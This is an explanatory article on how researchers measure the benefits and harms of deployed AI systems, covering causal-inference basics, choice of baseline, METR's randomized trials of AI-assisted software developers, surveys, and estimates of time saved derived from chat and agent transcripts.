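# Measuring the benefit and harm that deployed AI systems have actually caused

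## What it means to say an AI system caused a benefit or a harm

Research on the effects of deployed AI tries to establish how systems already in use have helped or harmed people. The systems include chatbots, coding assistants, diagnostic software and programs that rank job applicants. The effects include faster work, better or worse medical care, changed opinions, loneliness, lost income and injury. Economists, clinicians, psychologists, government evaluators and courts all study these effects, mostly with methods older than AI: randomized trials, comparisons around a sudden change in access, national statistics, logs of use, incident reports and evidence about single cases. All of these methods share a difficulty, because an effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe the latter.

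The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, notes that there were still few such evaluations. It does not cover technical benchmark testing, because measuring impact requires other evidence.

### Capability, use and impact

Public debate about AI often fails to distinguish between what a system can do in tests, how much people use it, and what changed in their lives because of it. FarmerChat, an advice service for smallholder farmers built by the organisation Digital Green, shows how much these can differ. On capability, the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, reports that further training raised the model's average recall on one crop-advice benchmark (roughly, the share of correct responses it retrieved) from 0.26 to above 0.5. On use, it reports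 that the service reaches about 1.6 million farmers in six countries and has logged 16 million interactions.

Neither figure measures harvests or incomes. In a survey in Kenya, around seven in ten users reported taking some practical action on the farm because of the advice. This is closer to evidence of benefit, but a farmer might have done the same on a neighbour's advice, and the action might not have helped. Usage figures are unclear even as evidence of satisfaction. People who opened the app's visual stories had longer sessions, which could mean they were interested or confused. Digital Green is now running randomized trials with two research institutions to find out whether the app makes farmers better off.

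Harms have the same structure. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, used misinformation as their example. A test can show that a model tends to produce false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who uses the system, the setting, and whether the product labels its output. Whether public knowledge suffers also depends on factors such as fact-checkers and trusted institutions. So a model with a low error rate may mislead more people than one with a high error rate if its users rely on it without checking.

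Most measurement has focused on AI systems' capabilities rather than their use or impact. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 academic articles, most of them published between 2017 and 2023. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% how users interact with the output (a measure could count more than once). There is less data on use, and even less on impact. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes disclosure of usage data as limited overall, and the main public repositories of AI incidents as voluntary and incompatible with one another.

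### The missing outcome

Statisticians define "what would have happened otherwise" precisely. If the outcome is the number of hours a junior lawyer needs to draft a contract, Y(1) is the hours she would need with the AI and Y(0) is the hours she would need without it. These are her potential outcomes, and the effect of the AI on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If she uses the AI, we can observe Y(1), and Y(0) is the counterfactual, the outcome she would have had without it. No one can observe both values for the same person, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

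The lawyer cannot find out what difference the AI made by drafting the contract again tomorrow without it, because she has already drafted it once. Repeating the trial works for a light switch, Holland's example, because flicking it once does not alter what it does next. Hernán and Robins (2020) give the conditions for a repeat trial in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook: the earlier exposure must leave no trace, and neither the effect nor the person's untreated outcome may change with time. The lawyer does not meet these conditions, and neither does a patient who has already had the diagnosis or a teenager who has already spent six months talking to a companion chatbot.

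What researchers can recover is an average. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in an outcome between everyone having the AI and no one having it:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean over a population. The left side contains differences that nobody can see. The right side contains two separate means, and different people can supply them: some who have the AI give information about E[Y(1)], others who lack it give information about E[Y(0)]. Everything then depends on which people end up in which group.

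### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

Suppose a firm employs 100 analysts. Fifty stronger analysts write reports that score 80 out of 100, and fifty weaker ones write reports that score 60. The firm makes an AI assistant available, but it has no effect on anyone's score. The stronger analysts are keener on new tools, so 40 of them use it, compared with 10 of the weaker ones. The 50 users average (40 × 80 + 10 × 60) / 50 = 76, and the 50 non-users average (10 × 80 + 40 × 60) / 50 = 64. Users outscore non-users by 12 points only because more of the stronger analysts chose to use the assistant, so it would be a mistake to attribute any of the gap to the assistant.

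Holland's algebra shows where the 12 points come from. If the AI has the same effect on everyone, then

users' mean − non-users' mean = average treatment effect + (users' mean Y(0) − non-users' mean Y(0))

The term in brackets is a selection effect, the gap that would have existed without any AI. Here the equation is 12 = 0 + 12. Selection can also make a helpful thing look harmful. Hernán and Robins imagine that aspirin halves the risk of death, but people who take it die at one and a half times the rate of people who don't, because doctors give it to patients at high risk. Similarly, if lonely people are more likely to seek out companion chatbots, users will be lonelier than other people even if the chatbots have no effect or help a little.

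If the firm instead tosses a coin to decide whether each analyst gets the AI, each group will on average contain 25 able and 25 less able analysts. Both groups will then average 70, and the difference between them will be zero, which is the AI's true effect in this example. Randomization works because each person's two potential outcomes exist before the toss and cannot influence it. The mean of Y(1) among those who get the AI is therefore expected to equal the mean of Y(1) in the whole population, and likewise for Y(0) among those who do not. Each group's average can therefore be used to estimate the average outcome that is missing for the other. In any one trial, one group may get 28 able analysts and the other 22, but this error is random, statisticians can estimate its likely size, and it tends to shrink as the groups grow.

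People in a randomised trial do not always use the AI they are offered. Suppose a company offers an assistant to 1,000 randomly chosen employees, of whom 600 use it and save five hours a month each, and 400 ignore it. The average saving across all 1,000 is three hours a month. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of offering people the AI whether or not they use it, and it is the relevant number for an employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone. Dividing three hours by the 60% who used the assistant gives the effect on users, five hours, provided that the offer alone changed nothing for those who ignored it and that nobody in the comparison group had access. Comparing the 600 users with everyone else instead would reintroduce selection bias, because the users chose to use the assistant.

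Random assignment is fairly easy with digital products. The UK guidance suggests randomizing who gets access, when they get it, or who receives encouragement and training to use a tool everyone already has. Encouragement suits systems too widespread to withhold, though the intention-to-treat effect is then the effect of the encouragement.

A trial also measures only one version of the product. Hernán and Robins warn that "the effect of a heart transplant" has no single value if surgeons differ in skill, and AI products have a similar problem because their models change quickly. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) considers the common case in which a new model predicts better than the one in the trial. The trial contains little evidence about what happens when the new model is right and the old one was wrong. The paper proposes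 checking the new model's predictions against the known answers from the old trial and treating their correctness as a sign of the direction in which each person's outcome would move. This gives upper and lower limits on the effect, under assumptions that are only partly testable with the data.

### Compared with what?

An effect is always relative to some alternative, as Holland stressed, and "no AI" is only one candidate. Imagine that 75% of people complete a tax return without error when they use a company's new chatbot. How much good the chatbot does depends on the comparison condition (the figures are invented):

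| Comparison condition | Error-free returns under it | Effect of the new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and no web | 40% | +35 points |
| Web search | 55% | +20 points |
| The company's model from last year | 68% | +7 points |
| A rival's current model | 74% | +1 point |

All four effects are correct. A government can use the 20-point effect to see roughly what chatbots have added to the web, and a user can use the 7-point effect to decide whether to upgrade. The 1-point effect measures what would be lost if this company alone withdrew its product and its users moved to the next-best model.

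The rival can make that last comparison for its own product and also find that withdrawing it would change almost nothing. Each company's marginal effect is close to zero, yet without any chatbots the error-free share would fall by about 20 points. When products are substitutes, their marginal effects do not add up to the effect of the technology, because each is measured with the other still in place.

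The same holds for harm. If two chatbots give the same dangerous medical advice at the same rate, and users would switch freely between them, either company can truthfully say that pulling its product would have prevented few injuries, even though the chatbots together may have caused many. Weighing benefit against harm requires measuring both against the same alternative, so a company can't fairly claim 20 points of benefit over web search and then discount its harms because a rival chatbot would have caused them.

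Writers on dangerous capabilities have argued over this choice of baseline for some years, under the name "marginal risk". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term for the risk that an openly released model adds to what existing alternatives already pose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates what the risk would be if there were no language models, largely from historical frequencies, and then estimates how much the models add. No such history exists for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system.

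One argument for using current models as the baseline is that a release adds little danger if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument about models that anyone can download, and adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines. However, the baseline rises with each release. If ten successive releases each raise the success rate of some kind of attack by two points, every release looks minor, but the total increase is 20 points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects on these grounds to comparing a model only with other available models. It objects especially to a developer comparing an open release with its own previous one, because the developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Including rivals'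 expected products in the baseline is even worse. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), every company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

A baseline fixed in the past leaves out defences developed since. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that email filters catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and recommends that analysts allow for new defences as well as existing ones. It is probably sensible to report two comparisons. Comparing a system with the next-best model helps show whether one company's withdrawal would help, while comparing it with a world without the technology helps show what the technology has done. Conditions without the technology become harder to observe as adoption spreads, which is one reason the UK guidance calls for evaluators to document ordinary practice before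 the AI is introduced.

### Who gains, who loses and over what period

The definition of potential outcomes used so far assumes that one person's result does not depend on who else has the AI, but it often does. If an applicant uses an AI-written letter to get an interview that another applicant would have had, a trial will show a benefit to users even though the number of interviews has not changed. Such spillovers are common in markets and schools, so a trial in which half the people have the AI may not show what happens when everyone has it.

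An AI system can also harm some people without the harm showing in its average effect. Hernán and Robins tabulate both potential outcomes for twenty invented heart patients. Ten would die with a transplant and ten without one, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would kill six people who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. Gross harm is the total harm to everyone the treatment leaves worse off, which is six deaths in this example. Net harm is gross harm minus the benefit to everyone else, which is zero here.

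Even a perfect trial would report only the net figure. It would find a death rate of one half in each group, and those rates fit a treatment that harms nobody and helps nobody as well as one that kills ten of the twenty and saves the other ten. For AI this matters a good deal. A chatbot that calms many distressed users and makes a few much worse could show no average effect, or a good one. Incident reports may reveal some of those few, but a tally of incidents is not gross harm either. It misses unreported cases and includes people who would have come to the same harm anyway. (Whether the AI harmed a particular person turns, in the simplest definition, on whether that person's Y(1) is worse than their Y(0).)

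An effect can also sound alarming as a relative increase but small as an absolute one. If a harm strikes three people in a million with the AI and one in a million without it, the risk has tripled, but it has risen by two in a million, or 200 additional people among 100 million users. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute figures for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

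A claim that an AI system caused a benefit or harm is incomplete without the people, outcome and period it covers. Statistical methods can't determine whose outcomes should count, or for how long. A homework assistant may raise a pupil's marks this week but lower them in an exam next year, and it may help the pupil while giving the teacher hours of extra checking. Even a flawless one-week study of pupils could miss both the later exam result and the teacher's extra work.

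### What each method can answer

A randomized trial can estimate the average effect of offering or using one version of a system, compared with a stated alternative, for the people enrolled and the period studied. A natural experiment, such as a ban that cuts off some people and not others, can do the same for those whose access changed, if the two groups' outcomes would otherwise have changed in parallel. Usage logs show how many people use a system for different purposes, and therefore how many could benefit or be harmed, but estimating an effect from them requires an assumption about what users would have done instead. Economy-wide statistics include spillovers and can show that output or employment changed, but they seldom show why. Incident reports can establish that a kind of harm occurs, but not how common it is. Average effects can't establish whether the AI made the difference for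 a particular person, but evidence about that person's case, such as chat records and medical history, can help establish this.

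## Randomized trials of AI at work

Work is one of the easier settings for a randomized trial because tasks are numerous, take hours rather than years, and have results that researchers can time or count. Many of these trials have involved software developers. The best known are two by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. The first, in early 2025, had a clear result that surprised the participants. The second began that August and largely failed because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

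### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of open-source software (programs whose code is public). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects were big, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial had five steps:

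1. Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without it.
3. A simulated coin toss assigned the task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed".
4. The developer did the work. If the toss allowed AI, the developer could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise all generative AI was off limits.
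5. Another developer usually reviewed the result. The first developer made any changes the reviewer wanted, then reported the hours spent before and after the review.

The developers finished 246 tasks this way, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Because METR randomized tasks rather than people, every developer could work under both conditions. With only 16 developers, randomizing by person could easily have put most of the fast ones in the same group.

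It also matters that the tasks were defined before they were randomly assigned. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, by writing wordier code or by making it easy to split one job into three. In this trial, counting lines would have misleadingly shown a large gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, looked at the ten developers who had both tasks with AI allowed and tasks without it, and estimated that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when AI was allowed.

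To compare the times, the researchers fitted a regression on logarithms, which in its simplest form is

log(time taken) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the toss allowed it and 0 if not. Using logarithms makes the comparison proportional, so a task that goes from 30 minutes to an hour counts the same as one that goes from two hours to four. The coefficient b then gives the percentage change in time due to AI, which is e^b − 1. The forecast term adjusts for how hard each task was, and the coin toss can't have influenced the forecasts because they came first. The adjustment made a real difference. On raw averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, but by chance the coin had given that group slightly harder tasks.

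After the adjustment, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The data are therefore consistent with a slowdown anywhere from very small to large, but not with a speed-up. This is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers did not use AI in about a sixth of the tasks where it was allowed.

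The result applies to the AI tools of February to June 2025, used by developers who knew their code extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time against generalizing it to all AI or to later models. Trials in other settings had already found gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) lists a laboratory experiment in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with AI, and three company experiments covering 4,867 developers, who completed 26% more tasks with it. The gains in the company experiments were largest for less experienced developers. These findings are compatible with METR's. In METR's trial, too, AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best, as one would expect if an assistant has little to offer somebody who already knows where the bug is. That explanation is tentative, because although Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible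 causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five, 16 developers are too few to test so many properly.

### Feeling faster while working slower

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%, so even after doing the work they were wrong by about 40 percentage points. Outside experts were further off, with economists who had read a detailed description of the trial predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

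The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, because they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

The recordings partly show where the time went. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for and checking output, and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to think they were working faster, but the evidence for this was unclear.

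The trial also relies on self-reports, since the developers recorded their own hours. But reporting that a task took three hours is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken without AI, and the researchers had screen recordings to check the reports against. The developers also believed that AI was helping. If that belief affected the hours they reported, it probably made work with AI look faster than it was.

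### How the comparison group disappeared

METR began repeating the trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task on their own. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The method was nearly the same, but METR paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

METR (2026) reports the results as changes in completion time:

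| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means that tasks took less time with AI. METR's phrase for the second row, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. This may be why *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes the returning developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged", although it went from 19% more time to 18% less. A percentage change in time also differs slightly from the matching change in speed. Someone who needs 18% less time per task can finish 22% more tasks in a day, because 1/0.82 is 1.22.

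Both late-2025 intervals include zero, but the larger problem was which developers and tasks had dropped out of the trial. Mainly for that reason, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) said in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI.

First, more developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Those who refused probably expected AI to help them the most. If they were even roughly right, the trial lost the people AI helps most and so understated AI's benefit.

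Among the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in a survey that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take twenty hours without AI, and AI saves 6% of the time on nine of them and 90% on the tenth. Across all ten, the saving is about 14%. If the developer withholds the tenth, even a properly randomized trial will measure a saving of about 6%, because it includes only the tasks that developers submit.

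The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse, because developers had less reason to accept tedious work, and so it pushed the estimate in the same direction. Unfinished work most likely did too. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they tended to abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining tasks without AI were unusually quick, which made the time saved by AI look smaller.

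Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did something unrelated while the agent ran. Counting the agent's whole running time makes AI look slower than it was, but counting only the minutes spent on prompts may leave out the time lost switching back and forth. Some developers also said that the finished work differed in quality between the two conditions, or that with agents they had begun to choose tasks that suited AI. The time saved on a task may not be worth much if someone took it on only because AI made it easy.

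METR thought its estimates were probably a lower bound for these developers, and that AI was probably speeding people up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that change.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), an outside analyst, used METR's published data to estimate roughly how much the missing people and tasks could have lowered the measured time saving. TFD first estimated a 6% saving across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain the most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the top of the range in the data, which gave a saving of about 20%.

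TFD deliberately chose high values and did not offer 20% as a best guess, but 20% isn't a ceiling either. Its assumption that half of all tasks are missing is probably too high, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, and METR thought this selection affected only a minority of tasks. But the calculation also assumes that the missing tasks resemble the best ones in the sample, and the developer with the twenty-hour jobs described a saving of 90%. Reanalysis can't rule out such cases, because the data don't include them.

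### Asking people instead

When people will not give up AI for an experiment, the easiest alternative is to ask them how much it helps. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about the value of their work as well as their speed, because people with a fast tool also do things they would otherwise have skipped. METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI.

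Across three such questions, the median respondent reported that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. The median gain in speed was threefold. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027.

METR had several reasons to doubt averages this high, though it did not think them implausible. The most obvious was its earlier trial, in which developers misjudged the effect by 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave lower answers than any other group in the survey. The answers to two of the questions should also have roughly matched but did not.

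METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Two others described feats that METR found hard to believe. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought even that gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

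The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and people with strong views about AI may have been the most likely to reply.

Subtracting 40 points from every survey answer would be a mistake, because that gap came from 16 developers who used older tools and were estimating time, not value. It shows that self-reports can have the wrong sign, but not how wrong they were in 2026. The survey is better evidence of what people believe, and those beliefs also determine who will agree to work without AI.

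### Trials for people who will not give up AI

Researchers have several ways around the problem. Each gives up something that the early-2025 trial had.

Researchers can give every participant the same task, so that nobody can hold back the jobs they would hate to do without AI. Such a trial can also be short, and people accept a day without AI more readily than months without it. METR lists short, intensive experiments with better pay among its options for the same reason. But the researchers then choose the work, and a task that strangers can finish in a day has to make sense without years of background. Knowledge built up over years may be why AI was of so little use to the developers in METR's first study.

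Another option is to compare two versions of AI, so that nobody has to go without. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that combined both ideas. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and everyone spent up to eight hours of active work speeding up the same fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result covers only one task, and because everyone had AI, the pilot could not show what either model adds to a person working alone.

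A gain like this may also fail to appear in everyday output. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied 297 developers who lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, after a US export-control order suspended it. Most of them moved to Opus 4.8. Hua measured the share of their pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, that were accepted within a week, and estimated that having Fable 5 raised it by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Opus 4.8 is a stronger comparison than Opus 4.6, and there was no random assignment. Acceptance is also a blunt measure here. More than 90% of these developers' changes were accepted within a week even before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for a better model to show an improvement, and in a sample that Hua checked, developers had accepted their own changes 95% of the time.

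#### Randomizing people instead of tasks

A trial can also randomly assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, because the same assignment applies to all of them. But those who most dislike working without AI have even more reason not to enroll, and the trial needs many more participants.

People differ a lot from one another, so a trial that compares two groups needs many participants to measure an effect precisely. Suppose developers' average times vary with a standard deviation of 40% of the mean. A trial that splits 57 developers into two groups would then have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, too wide to detect most of the effects in this section. Narrowing it to 5 points would take nearly 1,000 developers. Large companies have that many, which is why experiments like the one with 4,867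 developers happen inside them.

Those experiments usually count finished work, because nobody times thousands of employees task by task, so they share the weaknesses of such counts. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of these tools, notes that some field experiments found no significant change in accepted pull requests while another found a significant rise. Results may differ partly because researchers count different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across studies of AI coding assistants, with a single study typically using five.

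#### Holdout groups

In a long-term holdout, a firm that controls a tool gives it to nearly everyone but withholds it from a small random group for months or years. This can measure effects that build up slowly, such as lost skills or better products, which a one-day trial would miss. Holdouts are easiest to run when the people in the group barely notice, as with online shoppers who see a page without an AI feature. They are harder to run with employees, who notice that they don't have the tool and can often use a chatbot on their own phones.

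When people in the holdout group use AI anyway, the trial understates its effect. Suppose AI raises the output of anyone who uses it by 10 points, and 80% of ordinary staff use it, but so do 30% of the holdout group. The groups' average output will then differ by only (0.8 − 0.3) × 10 = 5 points. A firm that took the 5 points for the full effect would conclude that AI is half as useful as it is. The firm can correct for this by measuring actual use in both groups, provided the unofficial AI is about as good as the official one. It is harder to correct for people in the holdout group copying prompts or finished work from colleagues with access, because they then gain from AI without using it.

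#### Randomized encouragement

Suppose a firm gives all its staff an AI assistant and sends reminders about it to a random half of them. Among staff who get no reminder, 40% use the assistant. Among those who get one, 60% use it, and the reminded group's average output is 1 point higher than the other group's.

The reminder changed the behaviour of only 20% of people. Another 40% would have used the assistant anyway, and the last 40% ignored it either way. If the reminder made no difference to the output of those two groups, the whole 1-point rise came from the 20% who responded:

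effect on those who respond = 1 / (0.60 − 0.40) = 1 / 0.2 = 5 points

The calculation rests on several assumptions. The firm must choose at random who gets the reminder. The reminder must raise use by a clear margin, and it must not put off anyone who would otherwise have used the assistant. One person's use must not affect anyone else's output. The reminder must also affect output only by getting people to use the assistant, which is often the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the message includes a useful tip that adds 1 point to the output of the 40% who were already using the assistant. This accounts for 0.4 of the 1-point rise, so the real effect on those who responded is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 points, but the formula still gives 5.

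Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies the margin of error by five, so the firm would need about 25 times as many people to match the precision of a trial in which everyone followed their coin-flip assignment.

The closest real trial, reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), gave people new access instead of a reminder. It randomly assigned two months of Claude Code to 400 social scientists who had not yet taken up coding agents. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is short for social science, so the extra projects may still become papers, or the researchers may abandon them. Offering new access avoids the refusals that METR encountered, but only by leaving out the keenest users. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026), 248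 of the 1,208 recruited researchers already used coding agents, so the trial followed them separately. They had produced more research than the others before the trial began, which may be due as much to the kind of person who adopts early as to the tool.

The control group could use AI too. In the group with free access, 39% used AI to check the robustness of their results, against 28% of the control group, and the gaps for cleaning and analysing data were smaller. Free access probably also changed how existing AI users worked, for instance by moving them from a chatbot to an agent that writes and runs the code. The formula in the reminder example doesn't allow for that, because it assumes that the offer affects only people who start using AI because of it. Dividing the 14% by the 11-point difference gives about 127%, which would mean that these people more than doubled the number of projects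 they started, and that is hard to believe.

Randomly assigning reminders or free trials can't measure what AI does for committed users, because they use it whichever group they are assigned to. These users were also missing from METR's second trial. Studying them requires persuading them to stop. METR has suggested asking people how much money they would need to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random. This could be expensive. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, though METR considers this figure weak evidence. The study would still leave out anyone who wants more than the researchers can pay, so a larger budget would make the sample more representative as well as bigger.

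## From time saved to value produced

Usage logs cover the committed users whom trials miss, and they don't require anyone to give up AI. But logs have no control group, so researchers must estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Several teams now use a language model for this, and they find larger savings than most trials do. The estimated times may be wrong, and even accurate ones can overstate what people gained, because some of the work was hardly worth doing.

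### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic published an estimate of this kind in November 2025. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed to do the assistant's work, and how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude. The saving is then

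time saved = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI)

The tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut this by about 80%, to roughly 18 minutes. The saving was only 20% for checking diagnostic images but about 95% for compiling information from reports.

Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation in the United States. They used the median time for each task, because Claude sometimes judged that a piece of programming would take a person years. Claude also estimated how workers divide their time. It put programmers, for example, at 23% on writing and maintaining code. The national gain in labour productivity, which is output per unit of labour, is then a weighted sum over all tasks:

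gain ≈ Σ (task's share of US wages) × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

Tasks that did not appear in the conversations add nothing to the estimated gain. In METR's short version of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of US wages, and an 80% time saving makes those tasks five times as fast, so the gain is 0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.177, or roughly 17%. Tamkin and McCrory assumed that AI would take ten years to spread through the whole economy, which makes the gain about 1.8% a year. US labour productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019, so productivity growth would double.

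They presented this as an exercise rather than a forecast, since it assumes universal adoption and models no better than those of autumn 2025. They also suggested that it could be an approximate lower bound because models will improve, but that is true only if the estimated savings were about right.

### Checking a model's estimates of time

Tamkin and McCrory checked Claude's estimates by rewording the question and comparing the answers on 1,800 conversations. The correlations were between 0.89 and 0.93. This shows that the estimates are consistent but not that they are accurate, because estimates that were all wrong by the same amount would correlate just as well.

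The other check used 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual hours. Claude saw only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Using the logarithm of the hours, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.67. Claude did respectably given how little information it had. But correlation can't show whether estimates are too high overall, because doubling every estimate leaves it unchanged. Claude's estimates tended to be too high, especially for short tasks, though they were too low for long ones.

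An error in the overall level of the estimated times without AI would change the result a good deal. If the average task would have taken 45 minutes without AI, finishing it in 18 minutes saves 60% of the time, not 80%. The national gain becomes 0.11 × ln(2.5) ≈ 0.10, and the annual gain falls from 1.8% to 1.0%.

The 18-minute estimate could also be wrong, and Tamkin and McCrory had no recorded times to check it against. They asked Claude to allow for relevant work outside the conversation, but Claude could not see that work. Someone who spends another 27 minutes checking and correcting the output has saved half the time, not four-fifths. The randomized trials Tamkin and McCrory cite found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss, although these trials mostly used older models.

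The time a professional would take is also the wrong comparison for many users. Anthropic (2026) later classified 46% of Claude.ai conversations as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal. Without Claude, a student might have asked a classmate, and someone planning meals at home might not have planned them at all.

#### Allowing for failed tasks

The first estimate did not account for how often Claude failed. In January 2026 Anthropic corrected for this by multiplying the gain on each task by Claude's success rate on it. The overall success rate, as judged by Claude itself, was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% in the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The correction lowered the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 with the Claude.ai data and 1.0 with the API data.

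The correction may still be too small, because it counts a failed attempt as taking no time. If a third of 90-minute tasks fail after 18 minutes with Claude and the user then does them by hand, the average time is 18 + 90/3 = 48 minutes. The same short calculation then gives about 0.7 points a year instead of 1.2. Anthropic's version makes more sense if Claude fails only on parts of a task and people know in advance which parts to do themselves.

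The January report also reproduced the original 1.8 points before making this correction, but this was not independent confirmation. The new sample of a million conversations included many more rare tasks, so Anthropic had to decide how common a task must be to count. It chose a cut-off of 200 conversations because this gave 1.8 again. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have given about 5 points. The chosen cut-off is consistent with the earlier analysis, since it is close to the one that privacy rules had imposed on the smaller sample, but there is no reason in the data to prefer it to a lower one. The cut-off affects the result so much because the calculation applies the speed-up to all the hours Americans spend on a task, even if people seldom use Claude for it.

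### Transcripts from coding agents

METR tried a similar method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical employees produced in January 2026. GPT-5 read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful output. METR told it to leave out failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and then fixed.

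METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several agents. METR then divided the estimated time without AI by this total, which gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents in parallel, averaging at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others.

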